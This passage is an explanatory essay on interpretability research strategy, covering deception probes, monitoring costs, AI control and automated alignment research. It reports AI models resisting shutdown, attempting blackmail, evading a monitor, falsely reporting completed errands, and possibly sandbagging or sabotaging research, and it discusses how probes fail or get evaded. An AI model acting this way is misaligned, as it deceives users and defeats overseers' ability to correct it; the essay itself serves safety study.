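The team stopped there because it had answered its question about Gemini. But Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialised for programming may treat the script as another coding puzzle, but it couldn't investigate because the models are closed.

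A written chain of thought can also mislead. Nanda describes a study in which researchers asked models whether one chemical element had a larger atomic number than another, and also asked the reverse. The models sometimes answered yes to both. They wrote reasoning to support each answer but never mentioned that the order of the question had influenced it. In the shutdown study, the researchers used the chain of thought only to suggest an explanation, which they tested by changing the prompts.

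### Probes in production

The harmful-request experiment that went badly for SAEs also showed how well simple probes can work. A jailbreak often stops a model from refusing, but the model still represents the request as harmful, and a probe can read this from an earlier layer. When Wiblin asked whether probes could detect harmful intentions in an AI 99.9% of the time, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this was technically true but would impress people more than it should. The probe detected harmful intent in the user's prompt, which doesn't mean the model intended harm.

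Cost matters a great deal because a company has to run its monitors on every conversation. Nanda points out that a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini also doubles the budget Google needs for it. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues tested in 2026 cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a prompted monitor, so if the prompted monitor doubled the bill, the probes would add less than 0.01%. This work informed the probes Google now uses in production.

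Nanda warned in 2025 that nobody knew how well such monitors would withstand attacks, because attackers had not yet had much chance to break them. The 2026 probes were weak against attackers who adapt, which justifies some of that caution. Production probes have clearly succeeded in keeping monitoring costs low, but their success on security is more limited.

### Does planning for impact discourage science?

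In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the team's whole style of planning. He thinks reasoning about impact, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and rejecting any plan that would take longer than ten years.

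Ngo went on to criticise much of AI safety research for no longer trying to solve misalignment. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at real science that might have revealed something fundamental about intelligence, and pragmatic interpretability as closer to engineering. He worries that pragmatic interpretability could in practice drift towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and AI company leaders, though he doesn't consider it a central example of the trend he criticises.

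Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher whose discussions with the team had influenced its new approach, replied that some people simply believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of the world's progress happens this way. He argued that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can know in advance that they will be enough.

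Ngo and Shah disagree mainly about how often incremental work does harm. Ngo thinks unprincipled work can easily make things worse, so people who do it are relying on luck, though he doesn't believe that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence. Shah accepts that any particular piece of work might backfire but expects the total effect to be strongly positive. He also found Ngo's position odd for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah argued that if the outcome could go either way, many ordinary improvements should be able to shift it.

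Neither of them offered much evidence for his view of the total effect. On the narrower question of curiosity-driven research, Google DeepMind concedes that the most important insights may well come from undirected exploration, that its own researchers disagree about how much of it to do, and that part of the field should do it. But it expects too many people to choose such work anyway, because researchers enjoy it.

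Timelines affect how much weight Ngo's historical examples deserve. Newton's theory had centuries to become useful. If transformative AI is three years away, there is very little time to find a use for a discovery when nobody can see one yet.

Anthropic's experience gives Ngo some support, even over short periods. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began with an open question rather than a proxy task. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it attempted blackmail more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. In another project, researchers he supervised spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is. They eventually found a direction in the activations that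 seemed to represent it, and only then could they ask a testable question about whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak.

Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because its members have unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where there is almost always something interesting to find. It doesn't expect most researchers to have either. That seems a fair reason for a beginner to set a time limit, but it also means that Google DeepMind's best example of pragmatic research came from people who didn't follow its procedure.

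### What other laboratories chose

Anthropic has kept both programmes going. Lindsey led both the work on attribution graphs and the audit of Sonnet 4.5, and in 2025 Amodei still wanted something like a complete brain scan. At OpenAI, Gao's group has stayed with the ambitious programme. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, combines research on how to decompose networks with commercial applications. It needs to show customers that its tools are useful, which gives it a reason to test them on real tasks.

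Google DeepMind also changed course only partly. Three weeks after publishing its post, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models.

The Google DeepMind team's advice is about what the next researcher should do, so it depends on how many people at other laboratories already do each kind of work. The team admits this is hard to judge. Its impression is that most people in the field prefer curiosity-driven basic science, but it can't say how many are really attempting to reverse-engineer a whole network. If that number was already small in 2025, the case for persuading one more person to leave that work was weaker than the team believed, and it weakens further each time somebody takes the advice.

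## Do cheap methods fail on the cases that matter most?

The advice to work on cheap methods assumes that they will still work when people most need them. Many safety researchers worry most about a capable model that deliberately deceives its overseers. If probes catch careless falsehoods but miss that model's deception, having them ready by the deadline does little good, and the illustration's value of 1 unit for cheap work is far too high.

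### No confirmed examples

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they know are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has such statements for strategic deception, the most dangerous kind. In strategic deception, an AI systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

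They use three examples to explain why misleading behaviour isn't enough to show strategic deception. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by instinct. A dog that whines at the door may make its owner think it needs the toilet, when it has only learned that whining gets it into the garden. Only a poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically, because the player chooses the action based on what the opponent will believe. One way to distinguish the dog's behaviour from the poker player's is to see what each does when its target becomes suspicious.

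Language models raise the same problem. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to fool the monitor by describing applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a reflex, like the dog. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, but say that confirming this would take further investigation.

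Role-play makes labels even less certain. A widely used honesty test called MASK puts models in situations that create pressure to lie. In one, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also described its own rigid posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. When the researchers asked it who would probably write prompts like these, it very often named someone who does AI research. MASK counts the reply to the President as dishonest, although writing dialogue for a lying character isn't an attempt to fool anyone.

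A prompt can also change what a model believes. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. They think Gemini had probably come to believe this, in which case its false answers were sincere.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and find all of them useful but incomplete. One is to label a transcript as deceptive when the model's chain of thought contains an explicit intention to deceive. This evidence is usually clear, but the method misses deception that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. Researchers could also train a model to lie, but they might then be studying another reflex.

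*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reaches a similar view, rating strategic deception as only "weakly plausible" based on seven assessments of individual studies. It finds that none of the studies adequately separates strategic reasoning from patterns learned from chat data. This is mildly reassuring about current models, but it also means that developers may first encounter strategic deception, the hardest case, in a system they already depend on.

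None of this shows that detectors will fail. Smith and colleagues say that a detector trained on simple deception might generalise to strategic deception. But they object that nobody can test whether it has, and a company is unlikely to halt a profitable deployment because of an alarm nobody has been able to validate.

### How well do probes transfer between simpler lies?

Researchers can at least test whether a probe trained on one simple kind of lie recognises another. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They paired the beginning of each factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the", with two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and one telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They then trained a probe to tell from the activations which prompt the model had been given. They left off the end of each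 statement so that the probe could not simply learn whether the fact was true.

They then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own honest and deceptive answers. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive answer above a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe | Score on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard prompts about honest and deceptive people | 0.689 on average |
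| Best single probe, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 on average |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen with hindsight | 0.797 on average |
| Probe trained on part of the dataset itself | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |

The last row shows that the activations contained almost everything a probe needed. The other probes did worse because their training examples were unlike the lies in the test. Researchers lack training examples that match strategic deception by a frontier model. If a laboratory caught a model scheming and collected enough examples, it might be able to train a good probe within days, though the probe might detect only that model's way of scheming.

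The standard probe did worst on a part of MASK that pressures the model to deny facts it has learned, scoring 0.374, which is worse than guessing. In one example, the prompt made the model a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation. The model admitted that Boeing had known about software problems before two fatal crashes, and the probe flagged this as deceptive. A probe trained with prompts about outright lying classified the answer correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the standard probe sometimes flags a model for telling the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The standard probe also flagged a lot of innocent fiction.

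They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and to train a separate probe for each. When they generated test data for 16 known types, the matching probe beat the standard one on 12. This advice suits an organisation that knows what it is looking for, but it doesn't help with kinds of deception nobody has anticipated.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found even weaker transfer in the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion parameters. The tests covered false answers to factual questions, deceptive role-play, and MASK. Probes were almost perfect on the kind of deception they were trained on, but scored between 0.147 and 0.774 on the other kinds. Four of the six transfers were worse than guessing.

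Some of the probes' failures occur only because the training data was too narrow, and these are easy to fix. When the same model wrote in an unfamiliar style, such as sarcasm or pirate speech, ordinary probes fell to chance. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average score on four other styles rose to 0.983. But Kumar did not show that this fix also works across kinds of deception.

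Another of Kumar's results raises doubts about the near-perfect scores. In roughly 30–40% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the right answer despite an instruction to lie. The probes scored those examples just as highly as the successful lies. They may have been detecting an intention to deceive, or merely a prompt that asked for deception, which will be absent when a model deceives people for its own reasons.

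### A test on agents

Smith and colleagues suggested that agents might provide clearer examples, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models for this kind of contradiction on simulated errands such as shopping and sorting email. The models faced pressures that included misleading files, usage limits and threats to their future use. An auditor then compared what each agent told the user with a record of what it had done.

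One agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote a text file with the original filename, emailed that instead, and reported that it had sent the printable label. Another model ran out of permitted searches while cleaning up an inbox, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

Here the label doesn't depend on guessing what the model believed about the world, because the record shows what it had seen and done. The label still covers only misleading behaviour, not whether the agent intended to mislead anyone. The auditor was Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine language models tested, and it had one of the higher rates of deception.

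Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes could catch such reports by replaying the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model with public weights, and training probes on its activations. For explicit false claims, the probe's ranking score was close to perfect, at 0.979. But when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 2% of the other transcripts, the probe caught only 56.8% of the false claims, and when they set it to wrongly flag 1%, the probe caught 18.9%.

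Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a false claim. The first threshold would catch about 57 of them and raise 198 false alarms. The second would catch about 19 and raise 99 false alarms. A company could still use these alarms to decide which transcripts a more expensive monitor should read, but it could not safely take the lack of an alarm as a sign of honesty.

GLM-4.7-Flash was not one of the nine agents, so the probe measured how it represents another model's transcript. This method lets a company monitor agents whose activations it can't see. It also gives up the main advantage of looking inside a model, because the probe can't access anything the deceptive agent computed but left out of its text.

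### Acting on the signal

Any detector may get worse once developers act on it. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* describes several pragmatic approaches to safety as finding a signal of bad behaviour and optimising against it. Training against the signal can remove it without removing the behaviour, and models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. The commenter believes this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can be. Developers can delay the problem by using the signal only to choose between approaches, without training on it directly.

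Selection alone can still do a good deal of damage. Suppose a probe has an 80% chance of catching any deceptive model, and a developer discards each version that fails and builds another. If ten versions in a row are all deceptive, and the probe's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The developer will probably end up with a deceptive model that has passed the test, even though the probe is still as accurate on any single model as it was at the start.

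Deception may also be less easy to spot in future models. The most sophisticated examples of deception that Smith and colleagues know of all relied on written reasoning, because current models struggle to carry out complicated plans without it. If later models no longer needed to reason in words, that evidence would disappear.

A model might even have no internal state common to all its deceptions. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often wins with discovered attacks, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program may have no component that represents discovered attacks, because it finds each one by searching through possible moves. They don't think language models work quite this way. But if deception did arise like this, a probe would have no consistent signal to detect, and someone reverse-engineering the model would not find a deception circuit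 either.

### Gao's debugger

Leo Gao compares cheap methods to debugging a program with print statements. The programmer prints a few values, forms a theory and tries again. Each run gives only a little information, and the resulting picture can be confusing or misleading. A debugger shows what is happening inside the program, and programmers who start using one often suddenly discover that they had been making wrong assumptions.

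Gao thinks understanding a model's mechanisms would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, as when researchers want to know whether the model is scheming. This is a good answer to the problem of the dog and the poker player. A probe can't easily separate a reflex from a plan if nobody can label examples of either, but a researcher who could follow the computation might see whether the model was representing what its target would believe.

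He also expects understanding to make safety methods last longer. Someone who knows why a method works can better predict which changes to a model will break it, and may get some warning. Without that knowledge, they are like a user who fixes broken software by changing settings until the problem goes away.

The probe studies partly support this, since several probes scored almost perfectly until researchers changed the kind of lie. But Natarajan and colleagues found the Boeing error by reading individual answers, without reverse-engineering anything. Gao's comparison also assumes that the debugger works. His group's circuits explain simple tasks in small models, and Nanda says that simple steering was more effective than complex methods when Anthropic needed to investigate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

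The commenter who described the ceiling on pragmatic work thinks ambitious interpretability should have a much higher one if it succeeds in time. Researchers could use it to find and correct the cause of the problem behind each warning, which follows fairly directly from what it means to understand a model. It might also withstand optimisation better, but this is a conjecture that nobody can test properly until there is a mature tool to optimise against.

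### What is pragmatic work building towards?

Critics of pragmatic interpretability also worry that it will crowd out research that could eventually do better. Researchers can judge a project by what it taught them about a model or by how much it improved a safety metric. If they use only the metric to decide which projects continue, they may end one that taught them something important about a model's internals because a simpler method that doesn't examine the internals scored higher. These critics think a field that tries both to understand models and to improve safety metrics will do neither well, so researchers should commit to one.

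Google DeepMind's SAE experiment shows how metrics could crowd out understanding. The SAE probes scored worse on the metric, but the SAE had helped researchers notice that question marks were contaminating their data. However, the team's work on when reasoning models backtrack used a task to test an explanation, and the result would have been much less informative without that task. Whether metrics crowd out understanding depends a good deal on which tasks researchers choose and whether they get credit for discoveries that don't improve the score.

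It is harder to say which overall plan for safe AI the pragmatic camp's work belongs to. Ambitious interpretability could, in principle, support a guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly. It is much less clear how probes and steering vectors would change the outcome if a very capable model set out to deceive everyone.

### Nanda's portfolio

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) replies that interpretability won't provide the guarantee either. He used to think it could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI can easily say what people want to hear, while faking its thoughts seems much harder. He now thinks this argument applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability.

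In a footnote to *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Neel Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect any current line of research to achieve this for superintelligent AI, and thinks a breakthrough would probably have to come from AI systems doing research. He admits it is very hard to forecast how far a science can progress.

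One of his reasons is that proving a negative is very hard. Researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may have missed one, and it isn't clear whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to be sure. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Someone replied that existing explanations account for more like 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model that they address. A second reply was that many pieces can make sense individually and still combine into something nobody expects.

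Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability. He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", but he wants them used alongside other checks, such as reading and editing the chain of thought, comparing answers from copies of a model that can't coordinate, and setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions.

The value of such a portfolio depends heavily on whether its parts fail in different places. Suppose each of three checks catches 70% of deceptive actions. If their errors are independent, together they catch

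$$1 - 0.3^3 = 0.973$$

or 97.3%. If they all miss the same actions, they still catch only 70%. Even with full independence, it would take six such checks to reach 99.9%. If each one wrongly flagged 2% of honest actions, the six together would flag about 11%.

A probe and a text monitor probably make different mistakes on accidental falsehoods, so it is reasonable to hope that their errors are independent. That assumption is less safe when a model is deliberately deceptive, because it may be trying to get past every check at once. Interpretability could therefore be worth adding even if it is no more accurate than the other methods, as long as the model has less control over its activations than over its words.

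Nanda also disputes which cases matter most. The first transformative systems will probably be much less capable than superintelligence and far easier to monitor, but they could still be very dangerous. A method that works on them is valuable even if it fails on their successors. Pragmatic work could help keep these early systems under control while researchers use the time, and the systems' help, to find better methods.

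Some people who share that goal would choose different tools. One commenter on Nanda's post works on AI control, the design of safeguards that hold even if a model tries to get around them. The commenter thinks chain-of-thought monitoring is reasonably likely to fail on the models that most need controlling, because those models will reason in ways people can't read. Control researchers therefore rely mostly on limits to what a model is able to do. The commenter also doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that it was deceptive. If the commenter is right about that, it would be hard to persuade anyone with a bottom-up tool too, however good it was.

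### Is full understanding a realistic alternative?

A commenter on Gao's post thinks the ambitious programme's goal is unattainable if it is for a person to be able to answer any question about an AI system without delegating the work. The world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all. Giving the person plenty of time for each question doesn't solve the problem, because of the hidden structure elsewhere in the model that the commenter described.

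The ambitious camp could promise only answers that are more robust than those from pragmatic methods, though still short of proof. But the commenter doesn't see why it should then call itself ambitious. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and wants them to continue, because they seem especially likely to give researchers new abilities and to work on future systems very different from today's. So the two camps may disagree more about what to promise than about which projects to support.

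A mathematician commenting on the same post raised the possibility that researchers could explain a model's behaviour on each small region of its possible inputs and still have no explanation that covers all of them. The bottom-up programme would then have a transfer problem too, because a circuit that explains how a model behaves in ordinary conversation might not apply in the rare situation where the model has a reason to deceive someone. Attribution graphs already have a similar limit, since each one explains the model's behaviour on a single prompt.

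### If cheap work is worth 0.2

In the illustration, suppose four fifths of the value of cheap work was expected to come from cases where it turns out to fail. Its value then drops from 1 unit to 0.2. The table compares this with two less extreme versions of the objection. In one, cheap methods still work on models built in the next three years. In the other, both programmes fail equally on the hardest cases.

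| Assumption | Bottom-up, 50/30/20 | Cheap, 50/30/20 | Bottom-up, 20/30/50 | Cheap, 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.86 | 1.00 |
| Cheap work is worth 0.2 at every deadline | 0.96 | 0.20 | 1.86 | 0.20 |
| Cheap work is worth 1 at three years and 0.2 later | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.86 | 0.36 |
| Cheap work is worth 0.2 and a mature bottom-up programme 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

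If only cheap work loses value, the near-tie in the 50/30/20 case becomes a lead of almost five to one for the bottom-up programme. A researcher would then need to assign about 90% probability to the three-year deadline to prefer cheap work, assuming the two later deadlines keep their relative probabilities. Someone certain of the three-year deadline would still choose cheap work, because it would be worth 0.2 and the bottom-up programme would be worth nothing.

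The third row is closer to Gao's argument, since he expects cheap methods to break as models change. In this row, the choice depends more on the forecast. With probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, cheap work would be worth 0.84 and the bottom-up programme 0.33, so a researcher with very short timelines could accept Gao's point and still choose cheap methods.

In the last row, both programmes lose the same share of their value and the original ranking returns. Evidence that probes fail is therefore not enough to support the objection. In the 50/30/20 case with cheap work at 0.2, a mature bottom-up programme must be worth at least 2.1 units to beat the cheap work, so it can lose almost four fifths of its assumed value but no more. Nanda's doubts about reliability don't settle whether it would lose that much, because a tool can fall well short of 99.9% and still be far better than a probe.

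The studies of deception probes give good reason to value cheap work at less than 1 on the hardest cases. No mature bottom-up method exists, so there is no comparable evidence about how one would do on those cases. An early sign that bottom-up methods could do better would be a circuit-based tool that caught a kind of deception it was not designed for, in a model where probes trained on other lies had missed it.

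## Would automated research cancel the time argument?

In every calculation so far, the field completes one research-year per calendar year. That pace may increase. The shortest timelines are based on the assumption that AI agents will take over much of AI research, and the same agents could work on interpretability.

In June 2025, interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim replied to people who treat short timelines as a reason to give fundamental interpretability lower priority. Once agents automate AI research, he argued in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a collection of his short posts, they can fit decades of research into months or years. He expects interpretability to speed up about as much as capabilities work. The acceleration that brings the deadline closer would then bring mature interpretability closer too, and the two effects would cancel out.

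He uses "fundamental work" to mean new approaches, such as theories of how networks compute in superposition, new toy models and new ways of decomposing networks. He explicitly excludes scaling up existing methods such as SAEs. His claim applies only to timelines that are short because of automated research. He says interpretability might be quite hard, and accepts that some other work, including AI control and governance, becomes more important when timelines are short.

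He thinks interpretability may be even easier to automate than other AI research because it depends less on hardware. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chenhao Tan, 2025) calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the findings by intervening on the model.

One forecaster estimated which research areas AI would speed up tenfold first. The forecaster rated ten areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combined these ratings with some from language models, and took a weighted average. Interpretability scored 5.53, while five areas of capabilities research averaged 6.45. Interpretability did very well on hardware, scoring 7.88 to the 2.12 for improving pre-training algorithms, which supports Heimersheim. But it scored only 3.88 for the quality of its feedback, where pre-training scored 7.50. With feedback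 as good as pre-training's, interpretability would score about 6.6 overall, slightly above the capabilities average. The forecaster was very unsure of the weights, so the exact order means little, but the ratings suggest that better metrics and proxy tasks would do a lot to make Heimersheim's assumption true.

### Three years with fast agents

With a three-year deadline, the bottom-up programme in the illustration has no chance of maturing in time, because it cannot mature before research-year 5. Now suppose progress continues at its present pace for two years, and in the last year AI agents work ten times as fast as people. If they speed up all of the work, the field completes 2 + 10 = 12 research-years. That includes eight of the ten possible maturity dates (years 5 to 12), so a programme that is going to succeed has a 0.8 chance of maturing in time.

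Agents may not speed up everything, though. Let $p$ be the share of the work, measured by how long it takes today, that they do ten times faster. The remaining share, $1-p$, takes as long as before. Work that used to take a year now takes $(1-p) + p/10$ years, so the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/10}$$

This is a version of Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program will run when only part of it speeds up. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies it to the debate about how fast automated AI research could go.

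The table shows the result for three values of $p$. The last column is for someone who is certain of the three-year deadline and would get 1 unit from cheap work.

| Share of work that agents speed up | Speed-up in the last year | Research-years by the deadline | Chance of maturity | Programme's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 12 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Half | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

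The last tenth of the work accounts for more than half of the programme's value. For the programme to beat the cheaper methods, agents would have to speed up nearly 93% of its work. If they speed up only half, no agent speed would be enough, because even infinitely fast agents would only double the pace, and the field would reach research-year 4.

Someone unsure of the deadline needs less help from the agents. In the 50/30/20 case, speeding up 90% of the work in the last year before the three-year deadline raises the programme's value from 0.96 to 1.41, even if nothing changes for the later deadlines. Automation can therefore break the near-tie without completely cancelling the time argument.

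These figures may overstate the case for the programme. A tenfold speed-up is far greater than the 1.7-fold effect of AI that the AI Futures Project inferred for Anthropic in November. The table also leaves the cheaper work at 1 unit, although agents that can trace circuits can presumably build datasets for probes too.

The formula may also be too pessimistic. It assumes that researchers must do the slow steps in the same proportion as before, but they could sometimes run many more experiments instead of planning carefully. And a superhuman AI researcher, in the AI Futures Project's sense, would do the whole job better than the best humans, including whichever part was slowest. Anyone who expects such a system well before the deadline should set $p$ close to 1. A sceptic about AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress, instead expects that for some time there will be activities that AI systems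 aren't very good at.

### Which steps would stay slow?

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment research into four kinds and expects agents to take them over in order. The first and easiest is carrying out a clear specification, such as training an SAE on a chosen layer with given settings. Africa predicted in March that agents would do nearly all of this work within 6–12 months. The next is more open-ended technical work, such as deciding what a feature or a circuit represents.

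Formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question, is harder to automate. An example is asking whether a model's "persona" is a cluster of activations, a hidden factor behind them or something else. An agent can suggest 20 definitions, but Africa thinks a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. Africa expects AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast, with no larger speedup before about September 2027. The last kind of work to be automated is deciding which research directions deserve effort.

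Fundamental interpretability contains a lot of these later steps. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a complete explanation of a network, and agents could spend a great deal of effort improving a score on the wrong standard. Suppose half the work is execution, which becomes ten times faster, and half is formalisation, which becomes twice as fast. The overall speed-up is then

$$\frac{1}{0.5/10 + 0.5/2} \approx 3.3$$

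and the field completes about 5.3 research-years by the three-year deadline. The chance of maturity is 0.1, which is better than nothing but far from the 0.8 that Heimersheim's argument would need.

Review may be another slow step. According to Chenhao Tan, the bottleneck in 2025 moved from getting agents to run interpretability experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it. He is developing a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its results replicate, and whether its findings generalise. Agents may eventually do much of this checking too, but someone would still have to decide whether to trust their checks.

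Some research also has to happen in sequence. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* gives the example of finding out how best to interpret transformers. If each discovery depends on the one before, running a thousand agents side by side helps much less than running one agent that thinks faster. Another writer argues that a team of alignment researchers four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time, because each talented newcomer tends to start a new direction. Copies of one AI system might coordinate better, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes.

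### Fast agents that arrive late or can't be trusted

One commenter in Heimersheim's thread pointed out that nobody knows whether the big acceleration in research will come before or after the danger begins. If it comes after, its discoveries will be too late to help.

Joe Carlsmith writes in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research that he expects any AI system able to take control from humans could also do alignment research as well as top human experts. Somebody would therefore probably have such a system for at least some time before a loss of control. But he considers it an extremely serious possibility that this time would be too short. He sees no clever solution, and says people would have to slow capabilities development enough to get the work done.

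In the illustration, the length of that period matters about as much as the share of the work that agents can do.

| How long before the deadline agents arrive | Chance of maturity if they speed up all work | If they speed up 90% | If they speed up half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 months | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 months | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The same commenter worried that early research agents might be scheming, and might deliberately underperform just when people first needed them. Carlsmith also takes this seriously, as well as the possibility that the agents would sabotage their research. Even agents with no hidden aims could get good evaluations without doing good work.

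How much this matters depends on how easily people can evaluate the results. Carlsmith distinguishes research that tries to raise a number, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual research that people can assess only by thinking about it. He is fairly optimistic about the first two. An experiment that swaps one set of features for another and checks the model's answer is ordinary science, and a sceptic can repeat it. A new theory of what a feature is comes closer to conceptual research. When a human colleague proposes one, others usually have good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. They may not have that evidence about an AI agent, so they must rely more on checking the theory.

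Heimersheim's plan is awkwardly circular for interpretability, because people would like a reliable tool for finding out whether an agent is scheming before they let it do their research, but the agents would be building that tool. Existing imperfect methods, including probes and monitors that read the chain of thought, could help people watch the agents in the meantime. So someone who hopes to automate reverse-engineering has an extra reason to want cheap methods to work. The commenter in the thread similarly thinks that research on preventing AI systems from sabotaging their work becomes relatively more useful when timelines are short.

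### What should people leave for the agents?

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people have reason to start research now even if agents will do most of it, because an unfinished research agenda can guide future AI researchers. Without one, people would have to rely more on the agents' own judgement about which problems matter. The work could therefore be worth doing even if people alone would need decades to make it practical, and even for someone who gives almost no probability to long timelines.

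Heimersheim argues that the programme might still finish in time, while Nesov explains why human work before the acceleration could affect how well the acceleration goes. Nesov's main example is agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. He thinks language-model interpretability more plausibly has short-term uses, but in Heimersheim's thread Nesov extended his argument to more careful kinds of interpretability.

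Agents might not need the head start. The commenter who worried about scheming also suggested that, if things go well, agents may reinvent all earlier progress very quickly. At ten times the human pace, they would repeat a year of human research in about five weeks, which can still matter when time is short. In the illustration, if agents speed up all the work, one extra research-year before they arrive raises the chance of maturity from 0.8 to 0.9, which is worth 0.3 units to someone certain of the three-year deadline. The head start is worth much less if agents can skip the mistakes and dead ends that filled most of the human year.

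Human work may be more valuable for supervising the agents than for saving them time. Another reply to Heimersheim noted that only the AIs get decades of thinking time. People would still have only a few months to follow what the agents were developing, and would depend heavily on AI advice to understand it. This is a particular problem for interpretability, which is supposed to help people understand AI systems. If nobody can follow an agent's explanation of a model, people have to trust the agent instead of the model. They could still test some of the explanation's predictions, and those who had already thought hard about what makes a good explanation would know better which tests to demand.

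### Is the discount three or ten?

Two people have roughly estimated how much short timelines reduce the value of long-term work. The commenter in Heimersheim's thread was tempted to give research that depends fully on massive acceleration about a third as much priority if timelines are under about three years as if they are over ten years. One reason was that, on long timelines, the research benefits from the years before the agents arrive as well as from the agents themselves.

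Charbel-Raphaël, commenting on Nesov's post, guessed that short timelines make theory with no immediate application about ten times less useful. He agreed that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but thought an hour of deep theory would usually be better spent on something else. He also worried that the theory might point agents in the wrong direction, and that researchers who had spent years on it would look for reasons to continue. He would prefer empirical work, including interpretability of existing systems, so his estimate doesn't obviously apply to someone who studies circuits in a production model, though it might apply to someone who works only on toy models.

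Neither number comes from a calculation, but the illustration shows how each could arise. With fifteen years available, the programme is worth 3 units. With three years and agents that speed up 90% of the work, it is worth 0.9, a discount of about 3.3. If the agents speed up only 80%, the chance of maturity falls to 0.1 and the programme is worth 0.3, a discount of ten. People who give such different discounts may therefore disagree only about whether agents will speed up 90% or 80% of the work. The difference matters a good deal because a discount of three leaves the programme level with cheap work, at 1 unit, while a discount of ten leaves it at 0.3.

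Even if agents speed up everything, the programme is worth 2.4 units with a three-year deadline and 3 with the longer one. Heimersheim's two effects nearly cancel in that case.

### Preparing a handover

Nikola Jurkovic argues in a comment on Nesov's post that people who plan to hand research to agents should set different priorities from people who plan to finish it themselves. He expects the leaders of AI companies, or agents to whom they defer, to decide which projects the agents work on. If those leaders don't respect a line of research, nobody may ever pursue it. He therefore advises researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their work would help. He also thinks companies may for a time want human experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and will hire people with recognised credentials and good relations with the companies.

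The commenter johnswentworth thought Jurkovic was focusing on the wrong people. The commenter argued that no company stays far ahead for long, and that as long as one of them keeps selling access to nearly the best models, outside researchers can use them for whatever research they like. On this view, researchers should learn to use AI researchers productively and worry less about persuading executives.

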